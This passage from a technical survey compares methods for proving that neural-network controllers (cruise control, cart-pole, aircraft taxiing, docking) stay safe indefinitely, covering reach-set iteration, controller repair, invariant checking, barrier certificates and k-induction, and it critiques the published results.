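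For cruise control, the researchers trained 22 networks on the model from the first section. Training stopped when a network passed a performance check or reached 20 million steps. They then tried to verify the networks with exact sensor readings, and again with errors of up to 0.05 in the distance and speed.

In the cart-pole problem, the bad set contains every state in which the pole leans more than 12 degrees to either side. The cart's position has no limits, so a proof allows the cart to roll away as long as the pole stays up. Six networks were trained, one for each combination of three reward functions and two control periods, and all six were verified with both periods.

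| Problem | Template | Reported safe | Average $k$ | Average number of pieces | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Rectangles | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact readings | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
| Cruise control, errors up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, 0.001 s period | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
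| Cart-pole, 0.02 s period | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

Here $k$ is the step at which the containment test passed, and the pieces are the template polyhedra that remained after the verifier removed redundant ones.

With exact readings, the cruise-control proofs took 467 steps on average. Checking a whole training episode step by step would have taken 1,000 steps and proved safety only for the length of that episode.

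The number of pieces also stayed small. A verifier that follows two actions from every piece could double the number at each step, but these runs ended with about two pieces per step or fewer. The networks probably chose the same action throughout most pieces, and many successors must have fallen inside earlier sets.

Bacci and colleagues observe that the running time increases with the number of state variables, but other factors must matter too. A cart-pole step, with four variables, took about 2 s, while a cruise-control step, with six, took less than 0.6 s. The lookup table for the cart-pole's non-linear physics is a likely reason its steps took longer.

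### What the averages leave out

The average verification times for cruise control cover only the successful runs, and the 300 s limit excludes slow networks, so the drop from 171 s without noise to 124 s with it doesn't show that noise makes verification faster. If every failed run had used the full 300 s, the average over all 22 networks would be 183 s without noise and 260 s with it.

The cart-pole results come from only six networks, and the two success rates differ by a single network. The difference in $k$ is larger. The test passed after 27 steps on average (27 ms of motion) with the shorter period and after 100 steps (2 s) with the longer one.

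The success rates also depend on the hand-designed templates for cruise control and cart-pole. With rectangles and octagons, the method proved none of the cart-pole networks safe. Anyone who applies the method to a new system has to find a suitable template first, and the running times don't include the time spent on that.

### Do the printed models match the proofs?

The printed starting region for cruise control includes cars that no controller can save. The lead car starts between 40 and 50 m along the road and the following car between 0 and 10 m, so the gap can be as small as 30 m. The following car starts at 36 m/s, which is 8 m/s faster than the lead car, and it can brake at only 1 m/s². It needs 80 steps to slow to the lead car's speed, and in that time it gains

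$$0.1\,(8.0 + 7.9 + \dots + 0.1) = 32.4 \text{ m}.$$

A car that starts 30 m behind therefore crashes at step 59 even if it brakes the whole time. A sound verifier couldn't have returned "safe" for any network with this starting region, yet the table lists 20 such verdicts. Bacci's thesis has the same numbers.

The experiments may have used a different region or stronger brakes than those printed in the paper, or the prototype's bounds may have left out reachable states. The prototype is public, so someone could check which values it used. Until someone does, the cruise-control results show that the containment test can pass on trained networks, but they are weak evidence that these cars never crash.

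A smaller problem is that the thesis defines the ball's bad set as the single state in which height and velocity are both zero. In the printed equations, a ball lying on the ground doesn't have zero velocity, because the model subtracts 0.98 m/s for gravity at every step. Its velocity $v$ settles where $v = -0.9v - 0.98$, which is about $-0.52$ m/s. Avoiding the bad set therefore doesn't prove that the ball keeps bouncing, unless the program used a larger set than the thesis states.

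The cart-pole proofs still have the unresolved problem with the constant $M$ from the section on computing reach sets.

### What 5 out of 22 means

The noisy cruise-control runs don't support Bacci and colleagues' conclusion that only a small fraction of the networks remain safe. The other 17 runs ended in a time-out or an overlap with the bad set, and neither shows that a network is unsafe. Bacci and colleagues don't report how many runs ended in each way, or whether they searched for an actual crash.

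Noise makes the analysis harder even for a car that stays safe. The section on reach sets used a toy network that brakes above 28.5 m/s and accelerates below that. If its speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, it may take either action at any speed between 28.45 and 28.55 m/s, so the verifier has to follow both. A controller that can only brake or accelerate has to keep switching between them to hold a distance, so it spends much of its time near such a boundary, and the verifier has more pieces to process within the same 300 s.

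A proof that allows for noise is stronger than one that doesn't. Zero is one of the allowed errors, so the proof also covers the same network with exact readings.

### Analysing the network separately

Bacci and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one based on *range analysis*, which examines the network on its own and computes, for each action, the range of readings for which the network might choose that action. The verifier then replaces the network with these ranges. The simpler method failed for every network, either because the sets touched the bad set or because time ran out.

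A small example shows what separate ranges can lose. Suppose a network brakes whenever the gap in metres is less than ten times the closing speed in metres per second, and accelerates otherwise. For gaps of 0 to 50 m and speeds of 26 to 36 m/s, the ranges are:

| Action | Gaps | Speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 to 50 m | 26 to 33 m/s |
| Brake | 0 to 50 m | 28 to 36 m/s |

With a gap of 10 m and a speed of 32 m/s, the network brakes, and the gap shrinks by 8.2 m before the car stops closing in. But this state also lies within the ranges for accelerating, so the verifier must also consider the case where the car accelerates to 33 m/s. The gap would then shrink by 4.45 m, and the car would need another 12.75 m to slow down. It would crash, so the result is inconclusive. The MILP in the main method avoids this because it keeps the relationship between gap and speed that determines whether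 the network brakes or accelerates.

### Repairing a controller until the test passes

When verification fails, ReachECO changes the controller and verifies it again. Kresse and colleagues apply it to *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, which can be trained like neural networks but run as circuits of small lookup tables. Such a controller divides the state space into finitely many boxes, called policy cells, and takes one fixed action in each. As with Tian and colleagues' partition-based controllers, the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output.

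A repair works as follows:

1. ReachECO collects the boxes from which the current action may lead to a violation.
2. If a box came from merging several smaller ones, it recomputes them separately. If the alarm disappears, it turns off merging at that point and leaves the controller alone.
3. Otherwise it looks for a different action that keeps the system safe up to the step where the violation appeared. If there is none, it goes back one step and searches from there.
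4. A constraint solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the repairs work together, and tries to stay close to the original controller.
5. The analysis resumes from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

Going back is necessary because a crash can become unavoidable long before it happens. The solver is needed because trajectories can pass through the same cell at different times, and two repairs may require different actions there. If the search reaches the starting states without finding a solution, ReachECO returns "unknown".

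Kresse and colleagues trained five controllers for cruise control, and after repair all five passed the consecutive test within 200 steps. When ReachECO was given only the states that count as a crash, and full braking as the only replacement action, verification and repair took 19 s on average for cars up to 100 m apart. When it was also given the exact set of states that make a crash unavoidable, and 11 replacement actions to choose from, they took 2 s. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

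This success rate isn't comparable with the 20 out of 22 in the earlier study. Bacci and colleagues tested each trained network unchanged, while ReachECO could change a controller until it passed. The starting region also excluded all states from which a crash was unavoidable, so full braking was always a safe fallback.

### Docking and driving to a goal

Kresse and colleagues also tested ReachECO on Docking2D, in which a spacecraft approaches a docking point and must obey a speed limit that drops as it gets closer. The analysis took more than 850 steps for all the sets to reach the goal.

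| Controller | Safe test runs before repair | Cells changed | Time for verification and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 23 minutes |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 65 minutes |

The test runs in the table began in the region the proof covers. The changes affected less than 0.001% of the third controller's cells, which means it has more than 330 million cells. All three certificates cover only the time until docking, so they don't rely on a containment test.

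In Car2D, a car has to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed because the computed set touched the bad set at step 3. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 s, and the new controller passed.

Simulated runs almost never visited some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues point out that these cells may lead to rare crashes that the simulations missed, or that the alarm may have come from over-approximation. If one run in 1,000 ended in a crash, the chance of seeing no crashes in 1,000 independent runs would be 37%. The repair removes the alarm but doesn't show whether the original car was dangerous.

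These systems are small, with two state variables for cruise control and four for each of the other two tasks. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more variables the most important challenge for future work. They also wrote separate code for each problem to compute the sets between control instants, so a new system needs new code as well as a controller with a finite partition.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

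*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* examines an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s. A network uses an image from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. Since nobody can list all the images a real camera might produce, a second network generates an image from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers that represent variation in the scene. The results therefore apply to generated images.

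The verifier divides the positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, 16,384 in total. For each cell it computes which cells the aircraft could be in after one control period. It can then find later reach sets by following the links from cell to cell.

In one test, the aircraft started within 10 m of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, and the controller made one decision per second. The reach set shrank to a small area around the centre line and stopped changing after 20 s. A set that equals its predecessor passes the consecutive test, so the aircraft stays in that area from then on.

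The study also looks for all the cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway. It starts from the cells where the aircraft is off the runway and follows the links backwards, marking every cell that could lead there. No link leads from an unmarked cell to a marked one, so the unmarked cells form a safe invariant.

| Decisions per second | Share of cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
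| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |

More frequent decisions prevent the proof here, although they usually improve control. The cells are at least 15 cm wide, because 128 of them have to cover at least 20 m of starting positions. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by less than 1 cm in a hundredth of a second. Near the edge of a cell, that drift is enough to take it into the next one, and the verifier then has to treat every position in that cell as possible. Because this can happen 100 times a second, the computed set can move sideways at more than 15 m/s, although the aircraft's true sideways speed is below 0.9 m/s.

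In the cart-pole study, a shorter control period made proofs easier. Bacci and colleagues don't round their polyhedra to a grid, so small movements don't build up as they can with rounding.

For continuous control, the study replaces the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, so the verifier can follow the aircraft's motion over a whole time step before rounding to cells again. But the margins come from sampling the network, and two network verifiers could neither confirm nor refute them for about 80% of the cells. Most runs of one verifier timed out with a limit of 12 hours. Where the check finished, most margins were correct and a few were about 5% too small. Enlarging all margins by 10% reduced the share of safe cells only from 84% to 83%.

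The figures for one to 100 decisions per second also use sampled margins, so none of the percentages is fully proven. The finding that the reach set settles after 20 s has better support, because Katz and colleagues had already found this using bounds from a network verifier.

### Time limits in the annual competition

None of the 12 benchmarks in the 2026 competition asks whether a controller is safe for all time. Sasaki and colleagues list a finite time window for each:

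| Benchmark | Time window | Control decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 |
| Unicycle | 10 s | 50 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 s | 10 |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 20 |
| Double pendulum | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 |
| Airplane | 2 s | 20 |
| Attitude control | 3 s | 30 |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 50 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | 40 |
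| Navigation | 6 s | 30 |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | 500 |

A deadline makes sense for some of these tasks. The unicycle, for example, has to reach a target region, and its run can end there. But the cart-pole controller has to hold the pole almost perfectly upright from 8 to 10 s, and a controller that let it fall at 11 s would still meet the specification.

Eleven of the benchmarks involve at most 50 decisions. Cart-pole involves 500, and only CORA succeeded on it, but it had to shrink the starting range of every variable to 40% of its original width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the over-approximation worse. The networks are also small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

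The docking benchmark remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its non-linear speed limit. However, CORA's computed sets grew out of control while its simulated runs looked stable, so the reachability analysis is also a problem. JuliaReach, another tool in the competition, found a proof when the range of starting velocities was halved. ReachECO's Docking2D proofs cover a larger starting region and a longer task, but they don't solve the benchmark because they apply to different controllers.

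Verifiers that use containment are hard to compare without a shared unbounded-time problem. The two cruise-control studies, for example, differ in their models, controllers and starting regions. The competition could provide a common test by removing the end time from a benchmark such as cart-pole, where the controller already has to keep the system in a fixed region.

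## When is it better to propose an invariant and check it once?

Forward iteration grows its invariant out of the initial states. The alternative is to guess a set $S$ and check the three conditions for a safe invariant directly. Take the scalar system $x' = 0.5x + c$ with disturbances of up to 0.1 and the bad set $\{x \ge 3\}$. Starting from $[1, 2]$, exact forward iteration never settles, but the guess $S = [-1, 2]$ gives a proof in one line:

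$$[1, 2] \subseteq S, \qquad F(S) = [-0.6, 1.1] \subseteq S, \qquad S \cap \{x \ge 3\} = \emptyset.$$

A good guess leaves slack between the successors and the interval's edges. The interval $[-0.2, 2]$ is also an invariant, but the worst disturbance takes $-0.2$ exactly back to $-0.2$. If the verifier's bounds are loose by even a billionth, the check fails. With $[-1, 2]$, the lowest successor is 0.4 above the lower edge, so rough bounds are enough.

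### Separating the network from the physics

When the controller is a neural network, the hard part is showing that no step leaves $S$. Zhou and Tripakis explain in talk slides why existing tools struggled with this. *SMT solvers*, general-purpose programs for logical formulas with arithmetic, can express the whole condition but can't handle large networks. Network verifiers can handle them, but the ones they tried couldn't express physics as simple as $x' = x + 0.1a$, which adds the network's output to its input. The second problem has since become smaller, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* includes an example of this form.

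Zhou and Tripakis divide the work between the two kinds of tool. They connect them with a *bridge*, a list that pairs boxes of states with ranges of network outputs. The boxes together cover $S$, which must itself be a union of boxes. The procedure builds the bridge as it goes:

1. Take a box, starting with those that make up $S$.
2. Use auto_LiRPA to compute a range that contains every network output on that box.
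3. Ask the SMT solver Z3 whether every state in the box, combined with every output in the range, leads back into $S$. If so, the box is finished.
4. If every combination leads outside $S$, stop and reject the guess.
5. Otherwise cut the box in half along each dimension and repeat with the parts.

When no boxes are left, $S$ is an invariant. The procedure can also go on cutting for ever.

The bridge has to record states as well as outputs. Suppose a counter should run from 0 to 3 and start again, and the network outputs "add 1" at 0, 1 and 2 and "reset" at 3. A bridge that recorded only the two possible outputs would allow "add 1" at 3, and the check would fail because the counter could reach 4.

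In the experiments, a network steers a point through a plane towards a target. The point has to stay in a rectangle with $x$ between 0.22 and 0.98 and $y$ between 0.54 and 0.98. Zhou and Tripakis proposed a slightly smaller rectangle, 0.25 to 0.95 by 0.55 to 0.95, and used it for every network. In a second version of the task, each move is shortened by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1. These are four of the nine network sizes:

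| Neurons | Z3 alone | With a bridge | With a bridge, uncertain moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 52 s | 0.7 s | 0.8 s |
| 2 × 56 | 20 minutes | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 2 × 128 | over an hour | 2.2 s (guess rejected) | 1.4 s |
| 2 × 1,024 | over an hour | 1.9 s | 5.2 s |

The rejected guess doesn't show that the 2 × 128 network is unsafe. The tool found a box of states from which the point leaves the proposed rectangle, but the point starts in a small square elsewhere and may never reach that box. Even if it left the rectangle, it could still be in the safe region, which extends a little further.

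With uncertain moves, the tool rejects a guess only if it finds a box from which every possible move leads outside. If only the longest moves lead outside, it can neither accept nor reject the guess, so it keeps cutting.

For comparison, the verifier NNV took a few seconds to analyse 50 steps of the largest network without uncertainty. The unbounded proof therefore took no longer than a bounded one, although that time excludes finding the guess. Zhou and Tripakis leave automatic guessing to future work. Both tasks also have only two state variables, which keeps the number of boxes small.

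### Reusing a proof about permitted actions

Sometimes a guess can come from physics alone, before anyone has trained a network. In the small cruise-control model, let $r = v - 28$ be the speed at which the car closes in on the lead car, and let $S$ contain the states with

$$h > \tfrac{1}{2}(r + 0.05)^2 \ \text{ if } r > 0, \qquad h > 0 \ \text{ if } r \le 0.$$

One step of braking turns $h$ into $h - 0.1r$ and $r$ into $r - 0.1$. Since

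$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r + 0.05)^2 - 0.1r = \tfrac{1}{2}(r - 0.05)^2,$$

a car in $S$ that brakes is still in $S$ afterwards. It may accelerate only where that also leads back into $S$. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, $S$ begins at a gap of 8.2 m, and accelerating is permitted only above about 9 m.

A *control envelope* is a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. Any controller that obeys this envelope is safe for all time, so the proof doesn't have to be repeated for each network. We only need to check that the network never picks a forbidden action in $S$, and this check involves no physics.

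Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). The method starts from an envelope with a safety proof in *differential dynamic logic*, a logic for programs that combine decisions with differential equations. The ModelPlex tool converts the envelope into a formula for the permitted actions. A network verifier then searches the invariant for a state where the network's action violates the formula. If no such state exists, a theorem extends the envelope's safety proof to the network. The proof covers continuous motion, so it also holds between control instants.

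The boundary of $S$ above is curved, but network verifiers usually accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore add a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. The approximation may introduce false violations, so Mosaic rechecks each violation against the exact curves. This recheck is manageable because a ReLU network computes a single linear formula in each region of violations.

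On a cruise-control problem, Teuber and colleagues needed 47 to 300 s to verify a network or list all its violations. They also analysed eight networks from a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Each network has 270 neurons, and the previous advisory selects which one to use, as in ACAS Xu. For encounters with an aircraft in level flight, two networks stayed within the envelope, and the proofs took 21 and 17 minutes. One of these proofs depended on the second check with exact curves.

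The other six networks had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. Breaking an envelope doesn't always cause a collision, since an envelope may forbid harmless actions. But Teuber and colleagues describe a concrete failure in which a network reverses an instruction to climb, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Proofs for two networks don't show that the whole system is safe, because an encounter can pass from one network to another.

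VerSAILLE needs an envelope that somebody has already proved safe, and such envelopes exist for cruise control and collision avoidance. A braking car on the edge of $S$ moves exactly along that edge, leaving no slack for approximation error. A tool that approximates the physics would therefore fail there, however small its boxes. VerSAILLE avoids this problem because the logical proof treats the physics exactly.

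### Checking only the boundary

A system that moves continuously can't leave a set without crossing its boundary. By *Nagumo's theorem*, a closed set is invariant exactly when the motion at every boundary point leads inwards or along the boundary. The theorem assumes that the equations of motion determine a unique trajectory from each state.

*Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) applies this to linear physics and networks with ReLU-like neurons. Such a network divides the state space into regions and computes one linear formula in each. Along a flat piece of boundary inside one region, the outward speed is therefore also linear and is largest at a corner, so the verifier only has to check the corners.

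Suppose the set is a square with $x$ and $y$ between $-1$ and $1$, and on its right-hand edge the network makes $x$ change at the rate $0.5 - |y|$. The rate is $-0.5$ at both ends of the edge, so trajectories there move inwards, but it is $+0.5$ at the midpoint, where they escape. The network switches formulas at $y = 0$, so the midpoint is a corner of two regions and the check detects the escape.

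The same test works for a set with holes, such as a room with obstacles. It is also conclusive whether it passes or fails, because if a corner fails, some trajectory that starts in the set leaves it. That trajectory may be irrelevant if the system only starts in a small part of the set.

The number of regions and corners limits the method. For a mobile robot with two state variables, Jouret and colleagues report run times of 28 s for a network with 16 neurons in each of two layers and 76 minutes with 256 in each. For wagons connected by springs and a network of only 16 neurons, the time rose from 6 s with two state variables to 27 minutes with eight.

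The method also requires a controller that reacts continuously. If the controller acts every 0.1 s, the state in a discrete-time model can jump from inside the set to outside it without landing on the boundary, so checking the boundary isn't enough. The theorem also doesn't cover a network that switches abruptly between braking and accelerating.

### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* describes the set by a function $b$ that is positive on the initial states and negative on the bad set. If $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes along the motion of the closed loop, the condition is

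$$\dot b(x) \ge -\alpha\, b(x) \quad \text{wherever } b(x) \ge 0,$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. The closer $b$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It can shrink at most like $e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero.

For $\dot x = -x$ and the interval $[-1, 2]$, we can use $b(x) = (x + 1)(2 - x)$. Then $\dot b = 2x^2 - x$, and with $\alpha = 1$,

$$\dot b + b = x^2 + 2,$$

which is always positive. On the boundary, where $b = 0$, the condition reduces to Nagumo's. But it applies to the whole set, which suits verifiers that work with boxes and can't isolate a thin, curved boundary.

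α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* therefore rewrites the condition for a box that contains the whole set: at each point in the box, either $\dot b + \alpha b \ge 0$ or $b < 0$. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds, and splits the box where neither alternative is certain. It can bound derivatives too, so $b$ can itself be a neural network. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive.

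The tutorial also has a discrete-time version that allows for disturbances. A function $V$ is zero at a resting point and positive elsewhere, and it satisfies $V(x') \le (1 - \kappa)V(x) + \nu$, where $\nu$ bounds the effect of the disturbance. If $\nu \le \kappa\rho$, every successor $x'$ of a state with $V(x) \le \rho$ also satisfies $V(x') \le \rho$. For the scalar system, $V(x) = |x|$ works with $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$, so any $\rho$ of at least 0.2 gives an invariant. With $\rho = 2.5$, the interval $[-2.5, 2.5]$ contains $[1, 2]$ and avoids the bad set.

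Finding $b$ is usually harder than writing down the condition. One approach trains a neural network as the certificate, either alongside the controller or afterwards. Jouret and colleagues point out that if training fails, it is unclear whether no certificate exists or the search missed it. In 2023, they reported that the examples in earlier work of this kind had at most three state variables. A year later, Teuber and colleagues found that continuous-time verification was still limited to single-layer linear controllers. The tutorial's method processes many small boxes in parallel to try to ease this bottleneck.

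### Rescuing a guess that fails in one step

A guess can fail only because of states that no trajectory visits. *k-induction* can sometimes rescue it by looking at several steps together. It has two requirements:

1. The first $k$ states of every trajectory lie in $S$.
2. After any $k$ consecutive states in $S$, the next state is also in $S$.

Together they keep every trajectory in $S$ forever, and if $S$ does not overlap the bad set, the system is safe. For $k = 1$, this is the ordinary check.

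The upright box with half-width 1.42 fails the one-step check for the system that turns the state by 45 degrees at each step, because its corner at $(1.42, 1.42)$ turns to $(0, 2.01)$, outside the box. But the proof succeeds with $k = 2$, because two turns map the box onto itself and the first two states of every trajectory are in it.

The invariant behind this proof is the set of states in the box whose successor is also in the box. This set is an octagon, which the verifier uses without computing it.

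A larger $k$ can require much more computation. For example, suppose the cruise-control rule brakes at 27.9 m/s or more, and the proposed set $S$ contains all states with a positive gap and a speed of at most 36 m/s. The smallest $k$ that works is 81, because a car at 36 m/s needs 80 steps of braking before it stops closing in. With a neural network in place of the rule, an MILP would need 81 copies of the network. If $S$ had no speed limit, no $k$ would work, because a fast enough car with a large enough gap could stay in $S$ for $k$ steps and then crash.

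### Sets in which some action is safe

A *controlled invariant set* is a set in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The stopping-distance set above is an example, because braking always works. But showing that a set is controlled invariant doesn't verify any particular network. With a gap of 8.5 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s, a network that accelerates leaves the set, and a crash is then unavoidable. The α,β-CROWN tutorial gives a similar pair of conditions for barriers. The condition for a given controller uses that controller's output, while the *control barrier* condition uses the best available input.

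Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, look for the largest controlled invariant set of a system in which a neural network models part of the physics and the controller is not specified. Their algorithm starts with the whole permitted region, divided into boxes. For each box, it repeatedly looks for a single input that keeps the entire box inside the remaining set. If it finds none, it halves the box, or discards it if the box is already small. The algorithm must stop because there is a smallest box size.

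For a lane-keeping problem with two state variables, this took less than 4 s at the finest resolution. For navigation through a turbulent flow, modelled by a network with three layers of 256 neurons, it took 80 s with 1,024 intervals along each axis and 34 minutes with 4,096.

A second algorithm by Ye and colleagues finds states from which no input can keep the system in the permitted region forever. Removing these states from the initial set before verification would exclude, for example, the cars in Bacci and colleagues' printed starting region that crash even with full braking. The controlled invariant set could also serve as an envelope. For each box, the algorithm can supply inputs that keep the whole box inside the set. If the learned physics is accurate and a network always picks one of these inputs, the set is also an invariant for that network.

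### Guess or iterate?

Proposing an invariant and checking it once avoids the main causes of endless iteration. The proposed set can be unbounded, so drift does no harm, and slow convergence doesn't matter. Because the check covers only one step, errors can't build up over hundreds of steps. The same proposed set can also work for several networks, as in Zhou and Tripakis's experiments.

The drawback is that the network has to behave well everywhere in $S$. Training by trial and error gives it little practice in states it rarely visits, so its actions there may be poor. Forward iteration doesn't have to cover those states unless over-approximation brings them in. It can also find invariants that nobody would think to propose, such as those with hundreds of pieces in Bacci and colleagues' cruise-control proofs.

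The published running times don't show which approach takes less effort, because Zhou and Tripakis's times leave out the search for a guess and Bacci and colleagues' times leave out the design of the template. A template is partly a guess too, since it fixes the directions of the invariant's sides and the computer finds only their positions.
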